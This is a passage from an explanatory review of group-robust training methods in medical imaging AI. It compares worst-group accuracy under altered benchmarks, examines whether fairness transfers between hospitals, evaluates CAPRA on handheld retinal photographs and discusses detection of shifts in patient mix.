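They compared their method with four others that use true group labels. Two of these, LISA and PDE, are new here. LISA trains on blends of two images, and PDE starts with a small balanced set and gradually adds the rest of the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) on the original data and then on the altered data.

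| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1% → 65.9% | 94.1% → 91.7% | 89.3% → 59.8% |
| LISA | 73.3% → 42.9% | 89.2% → 79.1% | 89.3% → 60.6% |
| PDE | 72.6% → 65.3% | 90.3% → 84.4% | 91.0% → 56.3% |
| DFR, using training data only | 59.8% → 28.0% | 90.2% → 89.2% | 80.7% → 50.3% |
| Jo and colleagues | 73.6% → 71.8% | 95.1% → 93.7% | 90.4% → 72.1% |

The original Waterbirds data mislabel three landbird species as waterbirds. The researchers corrected this for the altered version, but retested only Group DRO and their own method on corrected original data. The true drops for the other three methods may therefore be larger than those in the table. Group DRO scored 90.6% on the original data with uncorrected labels, and using that score as the baseline would make the change appear to have helped.

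Group DRO dropped most on CelebA, where it lost almost 30 points of WGA. Its average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4% because blond men are a small part of the data. The new method scored 12 points higher than Group DRO on the altered images, but 18 points below its own result on the original ones. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because the original test set has only 180 blond men, few of them with glasses, and because men with glasses may be harder to classify for reasons other than their absence from training.

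The new method prepares for unfamiliar members by making the training examples harder. It replaces each example's loss with the highest loss the model would have if the example's features moved a short distance:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\left[\max_{\lVert z' - z(X)\rVert \le \epsilon_g} \ell(z', Y)\right], \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

Here $z(X)$ is the feature vector just before the last layer, and $\epsilon_g$ is the largest distance allowed for group $g$. Each training step has three parts:

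1. Pick an example and move its features in the direction that raises its loss, by no more than $\epsilon_g$.
2. Update the weight of the example's group, as in Group DRO, but using the higher loss.
3. Update the model to reduce that loss.

Smaller groups get larger distances because their training examples are less likely to represent the whole group. On the original Waterbirds data, the distance for the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land. When Jo and colleagues used a single distance for all the data and no group weights, WGA was much lower at every distance they tested.

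The researchers choose $\epsilon$ without images from the new site. They order each group's training images by similarity, hold out the 20% at one end and then the 20% at the other, and choose the value that gives the rarest group the highest accuracy on the held-out images. This imitates a shift in the kinds of variation already present in the training data, but it can't predict how a new camera will change the images.

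Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, take a similar approach. They move the examples rather than their features, and subtract a penalty that grows with the distance moved instead of strictly limiting that distance. The penalty rate is the same for every group, so a small group gets no extra allowance. They tested the method on financial data.

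Both methods assume known groups, and proxy groups could distort the distances that Jo and colleagues use. In the dilution example, the proxy minority has 140 patients and the real one has 50. Because the proxy minority is larger, the method would allow it a distance about 40% shorter than the real minority's, giving less protection to the group whose training data are least representative. Jo and colleagues did not test any method with inferred groups on the altered benchmarks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

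### Whether fairness transfers between hospitals

In real hospitals, several changes usually happen at once. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind Concept DRO, studied this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, using six chest X-ray datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They found statistically significant differences between sites in how common the diseases were and how the images looked, including within most demographic groups.

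The researchers trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six training methods, including Group DRO. The groups came from recorded age, sex and race, so errors in predicting groups could not affect the results. The researchers measured fairness as the gap between two groups in the rate of the error most likely to delay treatment. For a disease, this rate is the share of true cases that the model misses, and for the label "no finding", it is the share of ill patients whom the model calls healthy.

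At the original hospital, ERM models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Group-robust training could close this gap with little change in overall performance, using either Group DRO or DANN, a method that trains the network to remove group information from its features.

The researchers then tested the models on the other five datasets. Models that performed better overall in Boston also tended to do so elsewhere, but fairness was much less consistent. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, they calculated the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap on the external data:

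| Correlation between the two gaps | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| Negative | 5 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 or higher | 8 |

The highest reported correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98, for pleural effusion and age. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. A hospital can't assume that a model's fairness will transfer just because its overall accuracy does. The evidence on race comes from only the Boston and Stanford datasets, because the others don't record it.

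Yang and colleagues also show that a gap can arise when a model is used at a new site. An ERM model trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no finding called ill men and ill women healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points. Training at Stanford with sex as the group label would have had almost no gap to correct.

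If a developer has data from only one hospital, choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap there may not be the best strategy. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute, models whose features contained the least demographic information had smaller gaps on average than models chosen for their fairness in Boston. DANN also transferred better than the other training methods. But removing demographic information isn't always desirable, since sex or age can be a cause of disease.

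*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) reports further failures in two medical applications. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues argue that a remedy's success depends strongly on the structure of the shift, and they propose statistical tests to identify which relationships in the data have changed. The shifts they found were sometimes more complex than researchers usually assume, so a remedy that targets only group proportions may not be enough.

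### CAPRA on handheld retinal photographs

Li and colleagues tested CAPRA on one external dataset, mBRSET. They trained and calibrated it on BRSET's clinic photographs, then used it to grade diabetic retinopathy in mBRSET's handheld photographs without adjusting it on the new data. They compared the full method with the simpler version used in the previous section's BRSET test. Macro-F1 is the average across classes of a score that combines precision and recall.

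| Test | Simpler version | Full CAPRA |
|---|---|---|
| BRSET, balanced accuracy | 81.6 ± 1.6% | 80.2 ± 2.0% |
| BRSET, WGA | 72.9 ± 2.2% | 71.1 ± 2.5% |
| mBRSET, balanced accuracy | 66.8 ± 3.1% | 69.1 ± 2.7% |
| mBRSET, macro-F1 | 52.6 ± 3.7% | 60.8 ± 4.2% |

The simpler version scored slightly higher on the original data, and the full method scored higher on the handheld photographs (mBRSET). Li and colleagues conclude that calibration and weighting preserve subgroup information better when the equipment changes. But the balanced accuracy ranges overlap on both datasets, and the macro-F1 ranges on mBRSET are only 0.3 points apart. Balanced accuracy reflects only recall, so the larger gain in macro-F1 probably comes mostly from better precision.

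More seriously, the paper gives no worst-group figure for mBRSET, so it doesn't show whether the worst-served patients benefited. The comparison also has no model without CAPRA, so it can't show whether using predicted attributes helped at all on the new images. Moving to handheld cameras lowered the two versions' balanced accuracy by about 15 and 11 points, far more than the 2.3-point gap between them on the new images.

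The experiment also doesn't show how well the attribute predictors worked on mBRSET. One of CAPRA's axes on BRSET is the camera, which has a fixed list of values. If the list contains only clinic cameras, the predictor has to assign every photograph from a handheld camera to one of them. Calibration can't correct this, because the probabilities across the listed values still add up to 1.

Yang and colleagues found that models with more demographic information in their features tended to have larger fairness gaps. This is a concern for CAPRA, which gives its model predicted age and sex as inputs. The finding is only a correlation, and CAPRA's other tags describe the photograph rather than the patient, but it is a reason to measure the gaps at a new site before relying on the tags. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CAPRA needs testing at more hospitals and with more ways of taking images.

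### Detecting a change in the patients

Many safety checks look for unusual images. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, for example, scores each image by how closely it resembles the training data and flags those that don't. But if a hospital starts to see more patients from a group for which the model works poorly, each new image still resembles images in the training data, so the detector may not flag it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model trained on all age groups and then used mainly on older people. It shows that checking images one at a time is fundamentally limited in such cases, and that comparing whole sets of images can reveal the change.

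Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tested this on 130,486 retinal photographs. Their diabetic retinopathy model had a sensitivity between 0.50 and 0.79 depending on patients' ethnicity, so a change in the mix of patients could matter a great deal. The most effective test worked as follows:

1. Take one set of images from the validation data and one from current use.
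2. Train a classifier on part of each set to tell which set an image came from. This requires no diagnoses or group labels.
3. Test the classifier on the remaining images. If it does better than chance would explain, the two sets differ.

The number of images needed to detect a change depended on how visible the change was. With 500 training and 500 test images from each set, the test always detected a change to only lower-quality photographs or only patients with other conditions. A change to only female patients was much harder to detect, and the test found it only 79% of the time even with 30,000 training images. Changes towards ethnic groups that were rare in the original data were easier to detect than a change towards the largest group, which is useful because rare groups are often the ones on which a model performs worst.

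These were extreme changes, in which the new set contained only one kind of patient or image. Detection rates fell when the researchers made a change in image quality less extreme. A small hospital might therefore take some time to notice that a minority's share had risen from 5% to 20%.

Image-by-image detectors are still useful for images unlike any in the training data, but they have blind spots there too. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested 40 detection methods and found that their performance varied with the colour of an unfamiliar object in the image. Performance dropped more for methods based on a network's features than for those based on its confidence.

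Koch and colleagues point out that detecting a shift doesn't show that the model has become less accurate, so an alert should start an investigation. Predicted attributes could suggest which group has grown, but as the camera example shows, positive predictions can also rise because the attribute predictor has become less accurate. To find out whether the model now fails a particular group, the hospital would need diagnoses and recorded attributes for a sample of its recent patients.
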